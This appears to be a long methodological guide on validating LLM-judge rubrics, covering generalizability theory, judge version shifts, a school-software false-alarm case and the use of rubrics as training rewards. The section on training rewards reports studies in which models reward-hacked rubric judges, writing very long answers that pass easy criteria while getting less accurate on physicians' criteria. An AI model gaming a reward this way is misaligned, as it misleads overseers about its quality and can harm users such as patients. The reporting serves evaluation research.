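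If the two rubrics lead to different verdicts on about a fifth of the replies, the 95% intervals are roughly 6 to 14 points for the home advantage, 0 to 8 for the difference between rubrics, and −4 to 8 for the difference between prompt sets. Only the home advantage is clearly above zero. These intervals account for chance in which prompts were chosen but not in which teams wrote the rubrics, and two other teams might write very different rubrics from the same prompts.

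A shop that only needs a rubric for set B should compare 84% with 78% and choose rubric B, whether those 6 points come from the rubric's general quality or its fit to set B. The best choice in one place can differ from what the average result suggests, as Bucharova, Durka and colleagues (2017) show in *Are local plants the best for ecosystem restoration?* They grew six grassland species from up to four German regions in gardens in those regions. Local plants beat all the foreign ones in only 2 of 22 combinations of species and garden, and in 3 others at least one foreign type significantly beat the local plants. Yet when they pooled all six species, plants clearly grew larger at home than away. A rubric can likewise have a home advantage on average and still lose to another rubric on a particular set of prompts.

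### Random halves or different sources

The meaning of the 10 points depends on where the two sets came from. If someone shuffled a month of refund questions and gave half to each team, the sets differ only by chance. Neither rubric can then be usefully specialized, because both teams want the same things from the same kind of reply. The home advantage must come from fitting, such as a clause about delivery charges that suits one customer in set A. A random split is therefore another way to measure the fitting gap. It needs a second team but, unlike the first-draft control, doesn't need a draft written before anyone read the replies.

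If set A contains refund questions and set B contains warranty questions, some of the home advantage may be legitimate, because a team that reads only warranty questions should write criteria about diagnosing the fault. To separate this from fitting to particular prompts, the evaluator can also run both rubrics on held-out prompts from each source. If the home advantage is 10 points on the visible prompts and 6 on the held-out ones, then 4 points come from fitting to the visible prompts and 6 remain on new prompts of the same kind. Those 6 points are not a problem if the shop will use the rubric only on refunds, but they are a concern if it plans to use the rubric for all customer support.

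If a rubric helps a judge more on some kinds of prompt than on others, that alone doesn't show that the rubric is specialized. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) derived criteria from preferences about general conversation and measured how much they improved a judge's accuracy on several kinds of prompt. The gain was 6.6 points on chat, 2.6 on math and 2.1 on code. On safety, accuracy rose by 2.0 points for prompts that the model should refuse and did not improve for those it should answer. According to the paper, the large gain on chat is to be expected because the criteria came from conversations. That may be right, but the judge may also have had more room to improve on chat. Deriving criteria from math answers and testing them on both chat and math would help distinguish the two explanations.

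Different professional standards can also limit how well rubrics transfer. Deng and colleagues give this as a reason why model-written rubrics for HealthBench matched the physicians' criteria poorly when the example rubrics came from RubricBench. The overlap score was about 19% both with randomly chosen examples and with no examples. The RubricBench examples therefore didn't cause the mismatch, but they didn't supply the missing clinical knowledge either.

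Training on data from the same source does not always give the best results. *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026) trained systems to predict experts' ratings of counseling sessions from three collections. When tested on one collection, systems trained on the other two had an average correlation of 0.53 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.42 for systems trained on sessions from that collection. The larger size of the outside training sets explains part of the difference. In a simpler system that used only the scores of four LLM judges, outside training had an advantage of 0.057, which fell to 0.042 when the researchers matched the amount of training data. A team with 30 warranty questions and 300 questions from other inboxes may therefore do better to use both sets.

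### How much of a ranking would survive new prompts

The crossed design compares rubrics, but evaluators more often want to compare chatbots and need to know whether the ranking would hold with different prompts and criteria. They can calculate this with *generalizability theory*. Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser (1963) introduced the theory, treating reliability as how well evaluators can generalize from the scores they have to all the scores they would have accepted instead. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, describe the 1963 paper as the first on the subject.

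Suppose the shop tests several chatbots, called "systems" here, on the same prompts with the same criteria, and counts each pass as 1 and each fail as 0. The verdicts vary for seven reasons, and standard statistical software can estimate the variance due to each one from a complete grid of verdicts.

| Component | Meaning | Example variance |
|---|---|---|
| System | Some chatbots are better overall. | 0.04 |
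| Prompt | Some questions are harder for every chatbot. | 0.01 |
| Criterion | Some criteria are harder for every chatbot to meet. | 0.01 |
| System by prompt | One chatbot does better on gift cards, another on late parcels. | 0.06 |
| System by criterion | One chatbot is good at giving dates but bad at following the policy. | 0.01 |
| Prompt by criterion | A criterion is harder to meet on some questions, for every chatbot. | 0.01 |
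| Remainder | Effects of particular combinations of all three, and luck in the reply or verdict. | 0.10 |

Only the system variance is what the shop wants to measure. Hard prompts and hard criteria lower every chatbot's score by the same amount, so they don't affect the ranking. The other three components do affect it, and they shrink as the shop averages over more prompts (nₚ) and criteria (n_c):

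error variance = system by prompt / nₚ + system by criterion / n_c + remainder / (nₚ × n_c)

coefficient = system variance / (system variance + error variance)

With ten prompts and five criteria, the error variance is 0.06/10 + 0.01/5 + 0.10/50 = 0.010. The *generalizability coefficient* is 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.80. If the shop repeated the test with ten new prompts and five new criteria, it could expect a correlation of about 0.80 between the chatbots' old and new scores.

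| Prompts | Criteria | Verdicts per chatbot | Error variance | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 0.010 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.008 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 0.006 | 0.87 |

Doubling the prompts raises the coefficient more than doubling the criteria, though both require the same number of verdicts. With ten prompts, even an unlimited number of criteria would raise it only to 0.87.

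A coefficient of 0.80 is less useful when the shop has to choose between two chatbots. Each score has an error variance of 0.010, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of √0.020 ≈ 0.14, or 14 points. Two chatbots have to be about 28 points apart before the difference is statistically significant. The coefficient also depends on which chatbots are in the test. If they are similar enough that the system variance is only 0.01, the same prompts and criteria give a coefficient of 0.50.

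If the shop instead wants to know whether a chatbot meets a fixed standard, such as passing 80% of verdicts, the difficulty of the prompts and criteria also counts as error. This adds 0.01/10 + 0.01/5 + 0.01/50 to the error, and the coefficient falls to 0.75.

All these figures depend on treating the ten prompts as a sample from a larger pool. An evaluator who cares only about those ten can count the differences between chatbots on them as real, and the coefficient becomes (0.04 + 0.006) / 0.05 = 0.92. That is correct for those ten prompts but too high for generalizing to others, so anyone who reports a coefficient of 0.92 should also explain what the evaluator held fixed.

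#### When each prompt has its own criteria

With prompt-specific rubrics, ten prompts with five criteria each have 50 criteria in total. No criterion appears on two prompts, so the evaluator can't separate the system-by-criterion variance from the remainder. The two sum to 0.11, and the error variance is 0.06/10 + 0.11/50 = 0.0082. The coefficient is 0.83, slightly higher than with a general rubric, because the scores no longer depend on the same five criteria.

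This calculation assumes that the other variances stay the same, but they may not. Three of the five criteria for the broken kettle might depend on whether the chatbot noticed that the kettle is eight months old. A chatbot that misses this fails all three, which increases the system-by-prompt variance. A rise from 0.06 to 0.08 would bring the coefficient back to 0.80.

Adding prompts still helps more than adding criteria. With the original variances, doubling the criteria for each prompt raises the coefficient from 0.83 to 0.85, while doubling the prompts raises it to 0.91.

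### What schools learned about tasks

The system-by-prompt variance in the example is larger than the system variance. Educational researchers found a similar pattern when American states began to add practical tasks to their tests. Many people worried that scorers would disagree, but Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993) found in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* that trained scorers agreed very well, while students who did well on one task often did badly on another.

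In one of their studies, fifth and sixth graders tested how much water different paper towels hold, worked out what was inside electrical "mystery boxes", and experimented with sow bugs. The researchers also looked at other school tests and practical tests for Navy machinists and Marine riflemen.

| Test | Share of variance due to person by task | Coefficient with one task and one scorer | Tasks needed for about 0.80 |
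|---|---|---|---|
| Science experiments | 82% | 0.15 | 23 |
| Mathematics | 49% | 0.21 | 15 |
| California science test | 48% | 0.32 | 8 |
| Navy machinists | 60% | 0.19 | 17 |
| Marine riflemen | 55% | 0.12 | 35 |

Even quite similar tasks, such as the six mystery boxes, gave different rankings of the students. Linn, Burton and colleagues (1995) came to a similar conclusion in *Generalizability of New Standards Project 1993 Pilot Study Tasks in Mathematics*, estimating that students might need to complete 9 to 17 long tasks, each taking one to three hours.

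The explanation changed after Cronbach and others pointed out in 1997 that students usually did each task only once, so a poor result on the mystery boxes could be a lasting weakness or just a bad day. The 1993 report already contained a hint of this. Among 26 students who did two science tasks in both May and October, lasting differences between tasks accounted for 32% of the variance and differences that changed with the occasion for 59%. The original researchers reanalyzed their data in *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments* and accepted that both kinds of difference mattered.

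Chatbots pose the same problem because they can answer the same question differently each time. If each chatbot gives one reply per prompt, the system-by-prompt variance includes both lasting weaknesses and lucky or unlucky replies. Several replies per prompt would separate the two. If the shop includes every kind of question in the test, that helps with lasting weaknesses but not with luck. Extra replies to the same prompts reduce only the effect of luck, while extra prompts reduce the effects of both.

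### Estimates for language models and judges

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured these components for language models. Nine judges scored 42 systems (14 models, each in three configurations) three times each on prompts from several benchmarks, using a general 0-to-5 rubric. On MT-Bench, the system-by-prompt variance was 0.286, more than six times the system variance of 0.044. The ratio in the shop's example was only 1.5.

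Anand's results also show a limit to adding prompts. Judges disagree about which systems are better, and with a single judge, this disagreement stays the same however many prompts there are. The coefficient can't exceed

system variance / (system variance + system-by-judge variance)

On MT-Bench, this ceiling was 0.60 when the judge pool included a weak model and an outdated one, and 0.80 when it contained only the six current models. With the current models, it took five judges to reach a coefficient of 0.80 with 30 prompts. On two of the other three sets of prompts, one current judge was enough.

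The grading instructions made a large difference too. When Anand replaced the general rubric with MT-Bench's own instructions, 1-to-10 scale and reference answers, the share of variance due to systems rose from 4.8% to 8.4%. With a matched pool of eight judges, the number of judges needed to reach 0.80 fell from 18 to 3. Asking which of two answers is better raised the single-judge ceiling to 0.99, although that estimate rests on only 11 systems. With this method, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Evaluators can remove the average effect of this bias by showing each pair in both orders.

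The largest source of error depends on the task. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) examines how uncertain a benchmark's average score is, rather than how well it ranks systems. On a safety benchmark, the choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance in the average, judges' disagreements about particular items for another 17%, and the wording of the judge's instructions for less than 0.5%. On MMLU, which has an answer key and needs no judge, the choice of questions accounted for about 80%. An evaluator can't know in advance whether to spend money on prompts or judges, so Messing recommends a small pilot that varies both.

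Wording can affect individual judges more than its average effect suggests. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) tested different ways of instructing judges in several languages. The choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variance in scores, the instruction method explained 1.2%, and the combination of the two explained a further 5.6%. Instructions that raise one judge's scores may leave another's unchanged or lower them. This resembles a home advantage, with judges in place of prompt sets. To measure it with the same crossed design, a team that tuned its rubric with one judge can write a second version with another judge and run both versions under both judges.

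A coefficient estimated from only a few systems can be almost useless. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that differences in how models ranked on different safety benchmarks accounted for 59% of the random variance, and calculated a coefficient of 0.25 for the overall safety score. But the main analysis included only five models, so the 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.88. The shop would have the same difficulty with three or four chatbots. It could still estimate the error variance fairly well, because that estimate uses every verdict, and then work out how large a difference between chatbots must be to be distinguished from error.

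### Evidence from outside the rubric

A ranking can be stable and still measure the wrong quality. If the shop graded chatbots on hundreds of warranty questions with the no-questions criterion, the chatbots that never ask about the fault would rank highest every time. The system variance would be large and the coefficient close to 1.

In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) built a similar fault into simulated data. Three simulated models scored 120 requests by English learners for appropriateness, using four wordings of the same rubric, and all three models gave extra credit for length. Averaged over the models and wordings, the scores had a coefficient of 0.93 and a correlation of 0.88 with human scores. The bias appeared only when Kishore compared the gap between model and human scores with the length of each request. Requests one standard deviation longer got 0.23 points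 more than the human scores would justify, on a scale from 0 to 5. The bias even raised the coefficient, because differences in length counted as real differences between requests.

Real data show the same separation between stability and accuracy. Anand used SummEval, a collection of expert-rated summaries. Going from 10 articles and one judge to 50 articles and nine judges raised the coefficient from 0.71 to 0.96, but raised the rank correlation with the experts only from 0.60 to 0.71. Most of the later additions didn't improve that correlation. The judges' top three systems included 23% to 32% of the experts' top three, compared with 19% for a random choice.

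Psychologists look for two kinds of outside evidence. *Convergent evidence* is a strong relationship with other measures of the same quality. *Discriminant evidence* is a weak relationship with measures of different qualities. Suppose the shop surveys customers and compares their answers with the rubric's score for respecting the customer's time, which relies on the no-questions criterion. The correlations might look like this:

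| Correlation of the rubric's time score with | Refund replies | Warranty replies |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' ratings of how well the reply used their time | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Customers' ratings of politeness | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Shortness of the reply | 0.20 | 0.65 |

The score for refunds is related to the quality it is meant to measure and only weakly to the other qualities. On warranties, the score is hardly related to customers' time and mostly rewards short replies.

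Two measures of the same thing can have a low correlation. Shavelson and colleagues tested students' science skills by observation, notebooks, computer simulations and short written answers. The average correlation between methods was 0.42, and they concluded that the methods didn't converge. Their later reanalysis found that observation, notebooks and simulations were equally interchangeable, within the limits set by how much students' performance varied between tasks and occasions. Before rejecting its rubric, the shop should check that the survey gives stable results, since a single rating from each customer may not.

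A judge's agreement with human labels is convergent evidence, but much of that agreement could come from surface features of the answers, which would make the evidence weaker. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained simple models that saw only the surface form of answers. These models reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67% of the human votes in MT-Bench.

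In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), three models rated all 2,500 responses, while people rated only 300. The paper still used the human ratings as its main outside check because language models can share biases.

Discriminant evidence can also come from within the rubric. Graders commonly show a *halo effect*, where a good general impression raises the scores for every quality. *LLM Judges as Raters* measured this effect in 12 LLM judges that scored several traits of each essay, and tried to exclude real correlations between the traits. All the judges showed some halo effect, but on two sets of essays where two people had scored the same traits, no judge showed more than the person with the stronger effect. A strong correlation between the shop's scores for politeness and accuracy would be a reason to look for a halo effect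 in both the judge and the staff.

Aich and colleagues check the criteria themselves by mixing in impostors before rating how relevant each one is to the task. Some impostors are general statements about quality, and others come from a neighboring subject. For the refund rubric, these might be "The reply is well organized" and a criterion about repairing kettles. If the impostors are rated as high as the real criteria, the ratings provide no evidence that the rubric suits refunds.

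## Keeping a rubric valid when prompts, models and uses change

Suppose the shop freezes its refund rubric after the judge agrees with the staff on 84% of held-out replies. That figure applies to one judge grading one model's replies to one kind of question for one purpose. If any of these changes, the rubric can stop working, even if nobody edits it.

| Change | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of question | More "cannot assess" verdicts, or complaints about replies that passed | The staff grade replies to the new questions, and the manager compares each criterion's pass rate among good and bad ones. |
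| A new model writing the replies | Pass rates jump, replies get much longer, or the staff dislike replies that pass | The staff grade new replies without looking at the rubric and list faults that no criterion covers. |
| A new judge | Scores change on saved replies | The new judge rescores a fixed set of old replies. |
| A new use | None in the scores | The manager tests the rubric on the new decision. |

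The no-questions criterion would produce no "cannot assess" verdicts on warranty questions, so the shop's staff should grade a few dozen current replies every month instead of waiting for a sign that the rubric no longer fits.

A new model brings new faults, which an existing rubric may not cover. If last year's model was often rude and this year's is polite but invents order numbers, the new one will score well on a rubric full of criteria about tone. NAEP, the national testing program for American schools, faces a similar problem when new types of student answer turn up in later years. Its staff then add notes to the scoring and training materials on how they applied the scoring guide to those answers.

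A change in how scores are used is the easiest change to miss. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, 12 judges scored students' practice essays for Brazil's university entrance exam. They were about equally good at ranking the essays, with correlations with human scores between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Such differences matter little for ranking essays but a great deal for applying a pass mark. With the pass mark at 600, 56% of all essays passed on the human score but failed on the score from Amazon's Nova Lite. Correcting Nova Lite's average with 100 human-scored essays cut this to 10%, but another 16% of essays then passed on Nova Lite's score and failed on the human score.

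### When the judge changes

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* had three pairs of old and new model versions score the same research proposals, and distinguishes three outcomes. If only the average score changes, the evaluator can adjust the old scores. If the proposals' ranking changes, no adjustment will work, because two proposals with the same old score can have different new ones. The evaluator then has to rescore everything with the new judge. If the new judge gives nearly everything the same score, the evaluator shouldn't use it for that task.

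Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score. Its written comments were still specific to each proposal, so reading them alone would not have revealed the problem. Switching from version 3.1 to 3.2 changed 59% of the top 30% of proposals. Version 3.2 could still distinguish good code reviews from bad ones, and paraphrasing the instructions partly restored the spread of its proposal scores.

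About 200 judge calls on a fixed set are enough to tell these cases apart, according to the study. The set should contain both ordinary and constructed examples. On a constructed set, Gemma 4 was 0.30 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3, but on ordinary proposals the difference was only 0.11, which could be chance.

A newer judge isn't reliably better, either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive sizes of Qwen3 and successive releases of MiniMax as judges. The only robust improvement was from Qwen3's 1.7-billion-parameter model to its 4-billion-parameter one.

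#### Criteria that another model reads differently

Changing the judge may be riskier if a language model wrote the criteria. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) studied this with GER-Eval, a framework in which models write criteria for a task and then score responses with them. The study used five models from around 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, on four datasets with human ratings. The models usually wrote five to eight criteria per dataset, and most matched something in the human rubric.

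Each model then scored responses with its own criteria twice, once with sample scores in its instructions and once without. The two sets of scores agreed 69% of the time on average, compared with 71% when the models used the human-written criteria. The paper's tables therefore give little support for Siro and colleagues' conclusion that models understand their own criteria best.

Agreement between models depended heavily on what they were scoring. The models scored responses using criteria that Llama or GPT-4o had written, and the researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when judges give identical scores and about 0 when their scores are unrelated. On chatbot conversations, it was 0.73 to 0.81 for Llama's criteria and 0.40 to 0.78 for GPT-4o's. On summaries of biomedical papers, it did not exceed 0.19 for any criterion from either model. For Llama's coherence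 criterion, it fell from 0.79 on the conversations to 0.05 on the summaries.

The criteria may not be the only cause. Even with the human-written criteria, the models' scores for the biomedical summaries correlated with human scores at only −0.09 to 0.30, so these models may have been bad at grading such summaries. Current models know more biomedicine and might agree better. Still, two judges can apply a criterion the same way to conversations but differently to technical summaries, so a check on a new judge should cover every subject and report each criterion separately.

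### MagicSchool's false alarms

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened to a large set of rubrics in daily use at MagicSchool, which sells AI tools to schools. Each of the company's evaluators consists of a rubric and a judge, and checks the tools' output for one kind of failure, such as a false claim or unearned praise. If an evaluator flags a response, an analyst may review the response and decide whether to change the product.

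Over time, false alarms came to outnumber real failures. When a vendor upgraded the judge behind the factual accuracy evaluator, the evaluator's pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day, and the team had to investigate before it could rule out a real decline. A second model later reviewed 140,000 failures from six months of evaluations and could not confirm 94% of them.

The team made three changes to 21 evaluators:

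- **Repeated judging.** For most evaluators, the same judge now grades a response three to five times, and the response fails only if every run fails it.
- **A judge for each evaluator.** Claude Sonnet 4.5 handles 12 of them, GPT-5.4 handles eight and Claude Haiku 4.5 handles one.
- **Softer rubrics.** Many now require a failure to be unambiguous or to dominate the response. The old rubric for sycophancy failed any response with three phrases of excessive praise close together. The new one requires at least five, and the praise must also visibly crowd out the teaching.

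They measured the effect on 2,482 artificial cases, with the same responses before and after.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that pointed to a real failure | 24 | 43 |
| Precision (real failures as a share of flags) | 0.6% | 49% |

To check that the evaluators could still detect serious problems, the team also wrote 570 responses with blatant failures, 12 to 79 for each evaluator. The final versions caught all of them. During the revision, the team rejected one candidate rubric for student safety because it passed one of these responses, which ignored a student's distress and answered only the homework question.

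#### Were the test sets independent?

Neither set was independent of the tuning. Rohlfs and colleagues compared candidate versions on the same 2,482 cases that supply the final figures, and they say they held none back. They also used the 570 blatant failures to choose between candidates, so a score of 100% partly reflects that selection. When building that set, they dropped cases on which people and LLM judges disagreed, which removes the cases a judge is likely to miss. They say this filter did not apply to the cases on student safety and discrimination. Sonnet 4.5 also wrote the responses in the larger set and then helped to judge them.

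Lucky selection can't explain much of a fall from 4,002 flags to 88. The team checked the flags differently before and after, but that doesn't explain the improvement either, because even if the first check had missed as many real failures as it found, precision would have started at 1.2% instead of 0.6%. The improvement on these cases is real, and a fresh batch from the same generator would probably show most of it.

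Precision may be lower on live messages, because the team designed the artificial prompts to be likely to cause failures. If real failures were ten times rarer in live messages and false alarms were equally common, there would be about 4 real failures for every 45 false alarms, and precision would be about 9%. False alarms might be rarer too, but nobody has measured either rate in live messages.

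The 49% also combines evaluators with very different precision. Two of them, which detect cut-off and malformed responses, produced 30 of the 43 correct flags and no false ones. The other 19 together had a precision of 22% (13 of 58). All 20 flags from the completeness evaluator were false alarms.

The case also doesn't show how many moderate failures the evaluators now miss, and this can't be measured from the blatant failures. If a judge detects a subtle failure in 80% of runs, and the runs are independent, it will detect that failure in all five runs only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Missing more of these failures may be acceptable in exchange for a queue that analysts can read, and MagicSchool has separate real-time safeguards.

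The team didn't test the three changes separately. For three of the evaluators, going from one run to three cut flags by about 40%, and the team's records suggest that the softer rubrics accounted for most of the remaining drop. This makes the lack of held-out cases more concerning, because rubric edits can overfit. Testing on a new batch of artificial cases and a few hundred live responses graded by people would resolve most of these questions.

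### Using a rubric as a training reward

Evaluators usually check a rubric on ordinary responses, in which good qualities tend to go together. A support reply that says when a refund will arrive is probably careful in other ways too, so a criterion that checks for the time identifies good replies partly through that correlation. Training can break the correlation if the model is rewarded for stating a time, because it may learn to list the times for refunds, repairs and deliveries in every reply. Evaluators never checked the rubric on replies like these, so its good record on ordinary replies is weak evidence that it will grade these correctly.

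#### Rubrics as Rewards

Training on rubrics can work well. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, guided by a reference answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on these rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In one version, the judge checked each criterion and the reward was a weighted sum of the results. In the other, which did best overall, the judge read all the criteria and gave a single rating from 1 to 10.

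That second version beat training on ratings the judge gave without a rubric by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Using the same four general criteria for every question did worse than writing criteria for each one.

In a further experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

| Source of the reward | Score on held-out conversations |
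|---|---|
| Judge's rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model that saw no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by a model that saw a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

These prompts were held out, unlike those in most studies of rubric tuning. But GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the main HealthBench results, so any grading mistakes the trained model learned to exploit would also raise its test score. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but more trustworthy in this respect, because those questions have an answer key.

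Later work by some of the same researchers shows the concern about the judge was justified. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) again used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and had three stronger models check its verdicts. For criteria that the model being trained had only just begun to pass, all three stronger models rejected 39% of the passes early in the medical training and 65% by the end. With a better training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

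A better judge didn't fix the rubric, though. When the three strong models compared medical answers, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric but the original model on 78.4% without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much longer. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for including particular content, and only 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted material.

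#### Scores on an independent rubric

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured the same problem by training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics, with a weighted sum as the reward, and testing it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. The model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the conversation-specific criteria, which resemble the training rubrics. It fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on the consensus criteria, which physicians wrote and which were not used in training.

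After training, the model wrote about four times as much as before. Given only "My baby has a fever," it produced more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that message. One criterion required that the advice to get medical help not be buried in a long answer.

The study attributes much of the damage to adding up the scores for each criterion, which lets a model make up for missing the most important advice by passing several easy criteria. The researchers demonstrated this before any training by editing the original model's answers to 300 medical questions. Naming an extra item from the checklist, without discussing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

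They also trained models with the same criteria but different ways of combining them.

| Reward | Conversation-specific criteria | Physicians' consensus criteria |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Groups of criteria that count only if all pass | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |

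Changing the combination recovered up to 38% of the loss, while shortening answers by 42% recovered almost none. No version came close to the untrained model on the physicians' criteria, so changing the combination doesn't make these rubrics safe to train on.

The result also depends on the field. On comparable measures, quality fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The researchers don't know why writing improved. The experiments used small models, with 4 or 8 billion parameters.

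Before training on its rubric, a team can run the editing test on 20 good replies. The team adds an irrelevant fact to one copy of each reply and removes the key instruction from another. If the first edit raises the score or the second barely lowers it, the rubric isn't ready for training. The experiments with edited responses showed a similar problem, since rewriting answers to pass a model's rubric rarely made them pass more of the experts' criteria.

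During training, the team needs a second judge and a check that doesn't rely on the training rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has a stronger judge from another model family grade new kinds of prompt every 20 training steps, alongside the training judge. A growing gap between their scores suggests that the model is learning to exploit the training judge, since a consistently lenient judge would produce a steady gap. But both judges use the same rubric, so comparing them can't reveal what it leaves out. To find what is missing, the team needs criteria that play no part in the reward, or people who grade without a rubric.

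### Linking scores across versions

Every score should carry a version number that covers the criteria, their weights, the judge's model and its instructions. Changing any of these, even to fix a typo, creates a new version. Whoever runs the evaluation also needs to save the replies, since they can't be rescored otherwise.

To compare two versions, the shop keeps a fixed set of old replies with staff grades and scores it under both. Schools have long done this with human graders. NAEP requires its scorers to rescore answers from earlier years to show that results are comparable. NCES, the federal agency that runs the tests, reports exact agreement, the intraclass correlation and Cohen's kappa for these answers in *Reliability Statistics for Items Rescored for Current-Year Rater Consistency*. The choice of answers to rescore also matters, and Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022) examine it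 in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*. If half the replies in the shop's fixed set are bad but only a tenth of its ordinary replies are, the manager has to weight the good and bad replies to match the ordinary mix before estimating how much a new version changes the usual pass rate.

A small set can detect a change of judge. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, rescoring 20 essays detected four of five version changes at least 86% of the time, while the smallest change required about 100 essays. One upgrade would have made a group of students' scores appear to fall by 133 points. Matching each version's scores to human scores on 100 essays removed this false decline on average, with a typical error of 6.6 points.

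If the shop rescores continuously, it shouldn't run an ordinary significance test after every new score. Li found that this common practice raised a false alarm in 75% of test runs in which nothing had changed. Li uses a test that stays valid however often someone checks the results. A small team can more simply rescore once a month and test once.

The fixed set contains only old questions, so it can't show whether the rubric works on new ones. The monthly staff grades can show this if the manager picks the replies at random and hides the judge's verdicts from the staff.

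#### An improvement that came from the rubric

In May, 140 of 200 refund replies pass version 1 of the shop's rubric. At the end of the month, the manager changes the criterion about the money to accept a date as well as a number of days. In June, 164 of 200 replies pass version 2. The monthly report shows quality rising from 70% to 82%, although nobody has changed the model.

The manager then runs both versions, with the same judge, on both months' replies.

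| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Effect of the revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| May replies | 70% | 83% | +13 points |
| June replies | 69% | 82% | +13 points |
| Change from May to June | −1 point | −1 point | |

The revision added 13 points and the replies got 1 point worse, which gives the reported 12-point increase. With 200 replies a month, the 95% interval for the change under version 2 runs from about −8 to 6 points. The replies may have changed slightly, but there is no evidence that they improved.

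The table doesn't show which version is right. To find out, the staff grade the 26 replies from May that failed version 1 but pass version 2, without knowing why the manager picked them. If they accept 24, version 1 was too strict and the shop's replies were better than the May report indicated. If they accept only 5, version 2 passes bad replies.

This effect can be large. In MagicSchool's figures, the number of artificial cases without any flag rose from 396 of 2,482 (16%) before the revision to 2,410 (97%) afterward, although the responses were the same.

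#### When to stop comparing

These rules cover the cases a small team is likely to meet. They work best if the team agrees on them before anyone sees the new scores.

| Finding | What to do with the old scores |
|---|---|
| The new version moves all kinds of reply by about the same amount and keeps their order. | Adjust the old average, and mark the date of the change on any chart. |
| It moves refund and warranty replies by different amounts, or changes their order. | Rescore the old replies under the new version. |
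| It gives nearly every reply the same score, while the staff still see differences. | Keep the old version in use. |
| The purpose of a criterion has changed. | Start a new series, even if the averages match. |
| Agreement with fresh staff grades has fallen on current replies. | Stop reporting the trend until someone finds the cause. |
| Nobody saved the old replies. | Start a new series. |

If the shop stops caring about timing and rewards friendliness instead, for example, a pass rate that stays at 82% is a coincidence.
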